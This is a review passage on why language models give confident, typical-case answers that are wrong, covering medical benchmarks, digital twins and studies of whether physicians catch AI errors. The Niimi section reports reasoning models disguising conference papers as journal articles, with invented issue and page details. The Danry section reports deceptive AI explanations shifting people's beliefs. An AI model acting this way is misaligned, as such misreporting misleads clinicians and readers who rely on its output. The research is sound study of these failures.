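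Taking more samples can even make the majority answer less accurate. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The majority of 11 samples is then right only about 25% of the time. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed preferences of this kind, estimated separately for each question, reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in GPT-4.1's wrong majorities on GPQA. For five open models, they reproduced practically all of it.

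A different model may not share the preference. Llama-3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a probe on a second model's activations as it read the first model's answer. Combining this probe with the one on the first model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 81% and 93%. But agreement between models doesn't prove an answer right either. The paper on wrong majorities cites a comparison of more than 350 models, in which two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. This is compatible with the 9.6%, which is a share of all the first model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the second model got right. A second model helps mainly on questions that it gets right and the first gets wrong.

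### Reasoning under strict constraints

Reasoning before answering can help a model detect errors, but also detect that its answer breaks the user's rules. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten well-known journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science. The journal-only rule was hard to satisfy because much of the field's best-known work appears at conferences. The models couldn't search, and the prompt required them to fill in every field, including volume and page numbers, without the option of answering "I don't know". Niimi ran each model with reasoning turned up and with reasoning off or at a minimum.

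Students then looked up all the records. The counts below are out of 250 and come from Niimi's percentages and scores. The last row is the remainder.

| Record | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper that openly breaks the rule | 187 | 33 | 165 | 65 |
| Real paper altered to look like a journal article | 12 | 27 | 17 | 32 |
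| Invented paper | 20 | 27 | 15 | 30 |
| None of these errors | 31 | 163 | 53 | 123 |

Without reasoning, the models mostly listed real conference papers and labelled them as such, which visibly broke the instruction. With reasoning, these open violations fell sharply, but altered records roughly doubled. In one record, a model moved the paper "Autoformer" from the NeurIPS conference, where it appeared, to an IEEE journal and invented an issue number and page range. The title and authors are real, so a quick search would seem to confirm the reference.

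Niimi concludes that reasoning models replace honest violations with distortions that are harder to detect. The table supports a milder conclusion. Most of the violations that disappeared were replaced by records with none of the three errors, and only a minority by altered or invented ones. Some of the records in the last row still had small mistakes, such as a wrong page number. The number of records with fully correct details, whether or not they obeyed the rule, rose from 140 to 166 for GPT-5.2 but fell from 158 to 123 for Gemini.

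Even so, the distortions matter more than their number suggests. A lawyer who looks up an invented court opinion, like those in *Mata v. Avianca*, will find that it doesn't exist. Niimi imagines a legal assistant that, when required to supply binding precedent, presents a real lower-court ruling as a Supreme Court decision. A search would find that case, so the lawyer would have to check which court decided it to catch the error.

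### When reasoning catches the error

In other experiments, longer reasoning usually helped. It cut GPT-4's error rate on the snowballing questions from 83% to 4%, and the share of GPT-4.1-mini's high-agreement GPQA answers that were wrong from 39% to 28%. In a test of prompts on medical questions, models also made fewer errors when they wrote out their reasoning.

Whether reasoning exposes an error seems to depend mainly on whether the model has access to the facts that would reveal it. A model can test whether 13 divides 9,677 by doing the division, and it can compare a proposed route with the list of flights in the prompt. But reasoning can't reveal a journal article that the model never learned about. A model can also change its answer if it works through the problem first, whereas it tends to defend an answer that it explains afterwards. Early mistakes in the working can still lead to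 more, as when ChatGPT miscounted the flights leaving one city and then used a flight that didn't exist.

It probably also matters whether the model may report that it has failed. Niimi sensibly recommends allowing "I don't know" or another fallback answer, but no prompt in the experiment allowed one, so the experiment can't show how many of the distortions came from the ban on such answers.

In the hospital case, a model that reasons over the ward notes before writing could catch the false story about the tablet, because the notes record that the pharmacist withheld it. But the notes aren't enough to determine the cause of the faint, so more reasoning about that may only produce a better-argued guess, especially if the discharge form doesn't accept "unknown".

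## Experiments with cases that depart from the typical

To test whether a model is just giving the answer that fits the typical case, researchers take a familiar case, change the detail that decides it, and check whether the model's answer changes too. If it doesn't, the answer probably never depended on that detail. Repeating the original question can't reveal this when the model gives the same answer every time. The test works only if the change alters the correct answer, and it is most informative when the model got the original case right, because otherwise the model may lack knowledge of the subject.

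### Famous cases with one fact changed

Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) altered well-known puzzles and medical-ethics cases in *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning*. Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where two of them work, describes these examples:

| Familiar version | Altered version | Answer that no longer fits |
|---|---|---|
| A boy and his father are in a car crash. The surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The solution is that the surgeon is his mother. | The text states that the boy's father is the surgeon. | The surgeon is the boy's mother. |
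| Religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. | The parents have already agreed to the transfusion. | Doctors should override the parents' refusal. |

Some models still gave the old answer to the surgeon puzzle, and many gave the old answer to the transfusion case. The researchers ran each question ten times on seven models, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Mind Matters' *Chatbots Flunk at Resolving Medical Ethics Dilemmas*.

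A doctor who had spoken to the parents would notice the transfusion error at once. A member of an ethics committee who read only the model's advice might miss it, because the case for overriding parents' refusal of a transfusion is reasonable, even though it doesn't apply to this family.

These examples probably exaggerate how often the problem occurs on a ward. Famous puzzles appear many times in training text with the same solution, whereas an ordinary patient's notes aren't an altered version of a well-known text. A model might also treat the altered puzzle as a misprint of the original, as some people would.

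### Altered exam questions and patients

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the answer options but not the patient descriptions. They replaced the right answer in multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 questions. Accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 96% to 79% for o3-mini, the two reasoning models in the study. The other four models lost between 26 and 38 percentage points, and one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, ended at 43%.

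Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. But part of the drop may occur because the altered questions are harder. Choosing "none" requires rejecting every other option, whereas answering the original question only requires picking the best one. No doctors took the altered test, so the study doesn't show how much harder it is.

Ordinary exam scores do not reveal the weakness. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 unaltered questions from Japan's national medical exam.

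A larger test, *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), contains 5,383 pairs of patient cases covering 49 diseases. To make the second case in each pair, a language model replaced the details that distinguish the original disease from its closest alternative, so that the alternative became the correct diagnosis. Everything else stayed the same. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96% of those.

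| Model | Original case right | Both cases right | Kept the old diagnosis, of pairs with the original right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 16% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 11% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 12% | 43% |

The last column is weaker evidence of fixation than it looks, because the cases were hard by design. Chen and colleagues kept only those in which the source data made the two diseases almost equally probable. Someone who tossed a coin between them would get half the originals right and then keep the old diagnosis in half of those pairs, which is close to what GPT-5 did. The better evidence is that GPT-5 kept the old diagnosis more often than it moved to the new one, whereas a coin would pick each equally often. Out of every 100 pairs, GPT-5 got 54 originals right, then kept the old diagnosis in about 28 of those, moved to the new one in only 16, and named a third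 disease in the other ten.

Chen and colleagues also argue that it is harder to get more capable models to change a first diagnosis. But GPT-5 got both cases right more often than any other model they tested without an added reasoning framework, so a hospital would still have done better using it than a weaker model.

In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 ignored the deciding symptom. In some of the rest, it acknowledged the symptom but still argued for the old diagnosis. Those answers would falsely reassure a reader who checks whether the model noticed the unusual symptom.

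*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked six models to make a small, medically plausible change to a case that would shift the answer to a given alternative. The models succeeded in 228 of 900 attempts. In 57% of the failures, the change was plausible but didn't shift the answer, and in another 26% the model changed more than it needed to. These results suggest that a model can answer a question correctly without being able to say what would change the answer. They don't measure how often models miss a deciding detail, because writing such a change is a different skill from responding to one.

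### Asking for the missing detail

Sometimes the prompt lacks the deciding detail, and the right response is to ask for it. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) included this situation in mARC-QA, the test they present in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They wrote 100 questions in which familiar cues point to a wrong answer, and 53 of them offer the option of seeking more information.

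One question describes a lethargic patient who has no brain and whose brain-wave recording is abnormal. GPT-4o raised the possibility of bleeding inside the skull, which is reasonable for most patients with those signs but not for this one. The right choice was to take more history before treating anything, because the question leaves out how long the patient has been lethargic. Another question is about blood pressure in an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 followed the usual advice to recheck a doubtful reading, but suggested doing so on the forehead with a specialised cuff that doesn't exist.

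The best four models scored between 48% and 52%, and five physicians averaged 66%. The models were also overconfident, judged by how often they repeated their answers over 15 runs. All of the models date from around the end of 2024. The total score combines questions that call for more information with questions that don't, so it can't show how often a model assumes a usual value.

Newer models won't necessarily ask more, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.4.

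### A cipher that favours likely sentences

Language models also favour likely answers in tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. In a *shift cipher*, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". Decoding takes the same steps whether the hidden sentence is ordinary or odd. But in *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden sentence was a likely piece of English and 13% when it was unlikely. When they asked it to reverse a list of words, the corresponding figures were 97% and 53%. They had predicted this because a system trained to predict the next word should lean towards common text even when given a different task.

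Reasoning improved accuracy on both likely and unlikely sentences but did not close the gap between them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same group gave the cipher to o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. It also wrote more reasoning when the answer was unlikely. On rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word, it did almost as well as on the common versions. o1-preview came out in September 2024, so these accuracy figures are out of date.

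The underlying preferences persist, at least in small models. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models strings of random letters and asked which of the 26 possible shifts had produced them. A random string gives no reason to choose one shift over another, but each model clearly favoured some shifts, and these differed between models.

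Cheng and colleagues describe a model's preference for one answer over another as a sum:

y = u + δ + noise

Here y is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the first answer over the second, u is its default preference, and δ is the evidence in the prompt. With random letters, δ is zero, so only the default remains. They use this to describe the model's behaviour and don't claim that it reasons this way internally.

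The same calculation shows how a sensible default can produce a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a common disease is nine times as likely as a rare one, and the patient has a finding that is 36 times as likely in the rare disease. The odds are now 36 to 9 in favor of the rare disease, a probability of 80%. A model that gave the finding half its proper weight on the logarithmic scale would multiply the odds by 6 (the square root of 36) instead of 36. It would give the rare disease odds of 6 to 9, a probability of 40%, and diagnose the common one. This error would not show up in patients without the finding.

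### Predicting one person's answers

Studies of *digital twins* test for the same weakness in models that imitate people. A digital twin receives information about one real person and answers questions as that person would. Researchers can then ask the person the same questions.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison. The researchers created a "twin" of each participant by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to privacy. To calculate accuracy, they divided the average gap between the twin's and the person's answers by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. On a scale of 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. The correlation between the twins' and people's answers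 shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did so too.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full set of earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the model five hundred of a person's answers made its predictions almost no more accurate than giving it no information about the person. The correlation improved more, but a correlation of 0.2 is little use for predictions about an individual. Even after the best possible rescaling, the typical error of such predictions is only about 2% smaller than the error from predicting the true average for everyone, because √(1 − 0.2²) is about 0.98.

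A group average can be right while every individual prediction is poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If half a group answers 2 on a seven-point scale and the other half answers 6, a model that predicts 4 for everyone gets the average right but is off by two points for every person. A model can also rank people correctly and still predict their individual answers poorly. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 and 3, and twins built from full records 3 and 5. The second pair correctly shows who feels less in control, but both pairs are off by one point per person, and the second also gets the group average wrong.

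The real twins did not reliably get averages right. Their mean answers differed from the human means by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers also varied less than people's on 154 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Trying GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro didn't help, and the best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its word choice turned off.

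An earlier study built twins from two-hour interviews with over 1,000 people and reported much better results, including a higher correlation. But it calculated the correlation across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question. The difference matters because nearly everybody would rate a holiday above a dental appointment, so a model that gave the same typical answers for everyone could do well on the earlier study's measure without any information about the individuals.

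Errors can also be larger for some people than for others. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which four models used the posts of 125 Facebook users to complete a personality questionnaire as those users. GPT-4's average error on openness to experience was 0.50 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for random draws from the general population. Its error was about 1.1 points for the quarter of users with the lowest openness, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the top quarter. The median user scored 4.25, so a model that rates nearly everyone as open would be expected to produce this pattern. Gemma did slightly better on this trait without the posts than with them.

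GPT-4 is old and the other three models were small, so current models may extract more from such posts. The study still shows how averages can mislead. If Di Cursi and colleagues hadn't split the users up, an overall error of half a point would have looked like knowledge of individual users. Personal predictions matter most for users at the far end, as they do for a patient who would rather risk death than go back to hospital.

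### Clinical dilemmas without a right answer

Many clinical decisions have no single right answer, because reasonable doctors weigh the same considerations differently. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 such dilemmas for a test called VALUEPRISM. Each has two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them go home. The researchers gave each of 12 models every case ten times, and 25 US physicians answered each case once.

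In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. A typical model, by contrast, gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. The few times its recommendation changed were not concentrated in the cases that divided the physicians.

To estimate what lay behind the choices, Chandak and colleagues labelled each option by whether it promoted (+1), violated (−1) or didn't affect (0) each of four values: autonomy, which means respecting the patient's wishes, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice. They then fitted

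log odds of choosing option 1 = Σ w·Δ

where Δ is the difference between the two options' labels on a value and w is the weight of that value. They converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%. Autonomy got 44% for the physicians as a group but only 6% to 13% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The other eight models were no further from the group's overall profile than 95% of individual physicians were.

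The exact shares are not very reliable. When other physicians relabelled the options, the top value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models. The models' order by distance from the physicians changed much less, so the finding that a few models are unusual is more reliable than any figure for autonomy. The physicians were also volunteers, recruited mainly through academic hospitals.

The contrast between steady models and divided physicians also needs care, because it compares one model's repeated answers with the answers of 25 different people. A single physician asked ten times might be just as steady. Priorities varied considerably from model to model, and Chandak and colleagues found no significant difference between the spread of the models' priorities and that of the physicians'. Older models may have been more alike. *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large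 Language Models and Physicians* reports that GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B agreed with one another on 77% of ethics questions, while physicians agreed on 56%. Both results can be right, because that study compared answers and VALUEPRISM compared estimated priorities.

Chandak and colleagues worry about the scale at which a model would be used. Different doctors have different priorities, and patients who dislike one doctor's advice can get a second opinion. If a hospital uses the same model for everyone, all its patients get advice based on the same priorities.

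The models in VALUEPRISM occasionally changed their recommendation when given an identical prompt again, so finding a model that does this would not contradict its results. In about nine of the 50 cases, a typical model gave its less common answer at least twice in ten runs. These changes didn't occur in the cases where doctors disagree, as they would have to for the model to become more representative of medical opinion. They are a separate problem for the patient, whose advice then depends on chance.

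The researchers also altered the cases. Rerunning the same text changed 3% of three models' decisions, rewording it changed fewer than 9%, and reversing the ethically important sentences changed 23%. The models were therefore responding to content and not only to familiar phrasing. Not all of the 77% of decisions that stayed the same after a reversal were failures, since a reversed sentence doesn't always settle a case.

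A reader would have trouble seeing any of this in a single reply. On average, the models' explanations mentioned 86% of the relevant values, counting both sides equally, before recommending an option, so the discussion looks balanced even if the outcome is nearly fixed. Even without the instruction to pick an option, about 99% of replies still recommended one.

### How pooled preferences hide disagreement

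Post-training may be part of the reason for such steadiness. Suppose developers ask 100 people to compare two pieces of advice for a frail patient who has fainted, "return to hospital" and "stay at home with a visiting nurse", and 60 prefer hospital. A standard method gives each answer a score, r, and chooses the scores so that

share preferring hospital = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_hospital − r_home))

A share of 60% corresponds to a gap in scores of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The scores still reflect the disagreement, because a gap of 0.41 converts back to 60 to 40. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, and a constant, β, limits how far the model may move from its starting point. If the model began with equal probabilities, the odds of recommending hospital become e^(0.41/β) to 1. With β at 1, the model recommends hospital 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so about 98% of the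 time, even though 40% of people disagreed.

Pooling also loses information before any training starts. A 60–40 split could mean that everybody was nearly indifferent, or that 60 people felt strongly one way and 40 the other. Unless the developers record who gave which answer and why, the model can learn only that home is the less popular choice, not that it suits patients who dread hospital.

This arithmetic shows what pooled training can do, but it doesn't establish that pooled training produced the VALUEPRISM results, which don't compare models before and after post-training. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that instruction tuning made models worse at representing disagreement, which lends some support to that explanation.

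It is also unclear whether a model should reproduce the split. A model that recommended hospital to a random 60% of patients would match the raters perfectly but serve the patients badly. A patient needs a model that sets out both options and follows her priorities once it knows them. Chandak and colleagues call it an open question whether models can follow a patient's priorities, and cite evidence that this ability is limited so far.

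### When the typical answer is the best one

If nothing is known that sets a patient apart, the most common answer is most likely to be right, as in the invented dose example. Peng and colleagues' table may show the same pattern. A model given no information about the participants was almost as accurate as one given 500 of their answers, which suggests that for many questions a default answer is hard to improve on.

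Unusual details can also mislead. If the common disease is nine times as likely as the rare one, and a patient has a finding that is only three times as likely in the rare disease, the odds are still 3 to 1 in favour of the common disease. A doctor who switched diagnosis would be wrong three times out of four. Tests built from altered cases don't usually penalise this mistake, because every alteration is supposed to change the answer. A model that dropped the obvious diagnosis whenever it met a slightly unusual detail could do well on the altered half of such a test and still be dangerous in a clinic. VALUEPRISM's reworded cases guard against one version of this mistake, because the rewording shouldn't change the answer.

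Human experts also anchor on typical cases. Psychologists first described this habit in people, as the *Einstellung effect*, and the original surgeon puzzle works only because so many people assume that a surgeon is a man. On 20 of the 100 questions in mARC-QA, most of the five physicians answered incorrectly. DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine of those 20 and reliably wrong on eight, so a model and a doctor could each catch some of the other's mistakes.

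These defences depend on what was known at the time. They would cover a doctor who had to give the woman in the hospital example enoxaparin before her kidney result came back, but not the discharge summary, which was written when the notes already contained both that result and what she had told the nurse.

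## Experiments on readers: who notices the error

A false discharge summary does harm when the family doctor accepts it. To find out how often readers accept such errors, researchers show people a model's answers, some of them wrong, and record which ones they believe.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared several families of models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature. Early models often avoided answering. Larger models with more post-training gave sensible-looking wrong answers much more often, and human supervisors frequently overlooked these errors on difficult questions. The researchers found no range of easy questions where the models made no errors or people could be relied on to spot them. Some later models abstain far more, but newer experiments have further examined whether people notice the errors.

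Those experiments need to measure both the share of right answers that readers accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. A reader who believes everything accepts every right answer but catches no errors. An explanation helps only if it widens the gap between the two shares.

### Explanations for readers who cannot check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates online and gave each eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Most knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems.

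The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers, and the other four also saw some form of explanation. A second model wrote the one-sided explanations and the arguments for and against after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so they couldn't be a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments overall |
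|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Full written reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In experiments by Palod and colleagues, written reasoning made people more likely to accept right answers and no more likely to accept wrong ones, so it improved their overall judgment as much as arguments for and against the answer did. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though of wrong ones by only four percentage points. Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided explanations both persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against improve judgment. Their results support this conclusion for one-sided explanations but not for written reasoning.

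Still, the group given arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily arise by chance. None of the explanations helped much. The best groups judged 60% of answers correctly, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Knowledge of the subject made a larger difference. Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they immediately knew the solution judged the answer correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for those who said they couldn't solve the problem. People were poor at telling which explanations had helped them. When they rated the written reasoning as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers but judged only 56% correctly, compared with 67% when they rated it as unhelpful.

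Explanations written to mislead can have a stronger effect. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 people to rate 20 statements each from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each statement true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could revise their ratings. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation.

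Wrong labels with an explanation increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than wrong labels alone did. The false explanations also changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. People's initial ratings could account for some of this second difference, because someone who already rates a true headline 4 on the 1-to-5 scale can move up by only one point but down by three.

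Participants found explanations less credible when the reasons didn't support the conclusion, but this gives readers little protection when the reasons are false and do support it. Danry and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that blames vaccine production for the climate crisis, claiming that freeze-drying and chromatography give off carbon monoxide. Manufacturers use both processes, and the conclusion would follow if the claim about emissions were true, so a reader has to know something about the emissions to see the error.

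Danry and colleagues found that neither a reflective habit of mind nor a person's level of trust in AI necessarily reduced the effect of the false explanations. An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), describes the short test of reflection, which shows whether people resist the first answer that comes to mind.

Fluent wording may also make up for errors when users rate a system. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises research in which users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The equal ratings don't show whether users noticed the errors, because they may have marked the eloquent system down for its mistakes and up for its style by about the same amount. Even if staff notice errors, a hospital that chooses between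 two systems by staff ratings could end up with the less accurate one.

### Physicians and radiologists given wrong advice

Professionals have knowledge that most of these participants lacked, and several trials have tested whether it protects them from a model's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual resources. One group's advice had no errors. The researchers had deliberately put errors into the other group's advice on three of the six cases.

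Three physicians scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages include the three cases on which the second group also got good advice. If all of the difference came from the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points per case. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, so the effect on physicians who read the advice may have been larger. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, but it does show that many of them were still susceptible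 to the errors.

Long experience partly protects readers from being misled by errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

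| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists read mammograms correctly more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of them wrong. The AI product was imaginary, so the results show how radiologists respond to a suggestion they believe comes from AI. That suggestion was only a rating, so the study did not test what effect a well-written paragraph would add.

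*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were unaided. It also cites findings that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

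All these professionals had something to check the advice against. The radiologists had the mammogram, and the physicians in Pakistan had the case. The family doctor has only the summary, so medical experience wouldn't expose the false story about the tablet. Experience would help more with the enoxaparin dose, if the summary mentioned the patient's kidney function. The trials therefore probably overstate how well experts would spot errors in a document that is their only record.

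### Citations that seem to support the answer

Developers often add citations so that readers can check an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how physicians use these citations. The 46 participants worked in dermatology, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first unaided and then after seeing the answer from a retrieval system called CORA and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

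Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with CORA. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question a second time, because no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

The average hides a weakness in how physicians handled disagreement with the system. The table covers only decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

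| Decision | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician was right and resisted CORA's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who had the right answer nearly always kept it when they saw no support in the citations, but gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported the wrong answer. Trusting supportive citations was still a sensible rule in general. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer and 66% of the time when they didn't. The rule failed on the few errors that looked well supported, which are the ones readers most need citations to help them catch.

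Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians did not reliably distinguish a passage on the right subject from one that establishes the answer. In the hospital example, a linked page giving the standard dose of enoxaparin would be on the right subject but wouldn't establish the dose for a woman with failing kidneys.

The researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so they can't show that the citations caused physicians to switch. A physician who already found the wrong answer tempting may have been more likely both to see support for it and to adopt it. The difference between 35% and 92% is too large to explain by chance, but its exact size is uncertain because the figures on wrong advice come from only 48 decisions.

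### Warnings, accuracy cues and training

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested 419 people and found that a warning about possible inaccuracies lowered their ratings of false text but not of genuine text. A warning may have less effect when people see it under every answer for a year than when they see it in a single session.

More specific warnings have helped physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating for the advice. That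 group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The ratings were the average of scores from three language models of different families. The cues probably looked better in the trial than they would in practice, because the researchers had planted the errors and the three models had no particular reason to share them. Models often share the errors they make on their own. If all three also rated the standard dose as correct for the woman with failing kidneys, the light would be green. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure.

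Another approach is to teach people where a model tends to fail. An earlier attempt with GPT-3.5 didn't make people more accurate when they worked with the model, and Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. They looked for groups of questions worth warning people about, using two measures:

coverage = the model's errors in the group / all of its errors

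error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

A group of questions with high coverage contains many of the model's errors, and one with a high error ratio gives people good reason to distrust the model on those questions. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, which means the model gets at least one question in three wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which together contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which contained 11.2%. A person who learned to recognize that group perfectly would still have no warning about almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors.

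Part of the earlier failure may come from how researchers measured success. In a user study, Stringham and colleagues found that teaching people failure patterns made them better at predicting when the model would go wrong, although it hadn't improved the joint accuracy of people and model. Someone can rightly distrust an answer and still not know the correct one. Distrust would be enough reason for the family doctor to phone the ward, but participants in an exam-style experiment have nobody to call, so joint accuracy undervalues this kind of training. Stringham and colleagues also tried automatic methods for finding failure patterns, with mixed results, so a hospital might not know which patterns to teach.

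It also matters whether a reader sets out to check. *EduPanel* (2026) tested software that rates teaching videos and had experts say how much they agreed with each of its outputs. They agreed less with a planted error than with a correct output 77% of the time. They rarely changed their own ratings afterwards, which avoids harm from the software's errors but also means they benefit little when it is right.

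People who are free to choose often don't check. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave users of a search chatbot access to fact-checking tools. Some always used them and others never did, depending on the user's characteristics. If doctors divide in the same way, an average checking rate of 50% could mean that half of them never check and pass on every error they receive. In the same study, a warm tone also led users to agree with more of the chatbot's wrong answers.

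### When fewer errors lead to less checking

Readers in these experiments met far more errors than they would in most daily work. Half of DeepSeek's answers were wrong, and in both trials that used ChatGPT, the advice was wrong on half of the cases. The sessions were also short: about 20 minutes for the exam problems and 20 to 30 minutes for the dermatology questions. No patient could come to harm, and many participants in the other studies were members of the public. Doctors may take more care when they are responsible for a real patient. They may also become less careful after reading 200 accurate summaries in a row, which a single session can't show.

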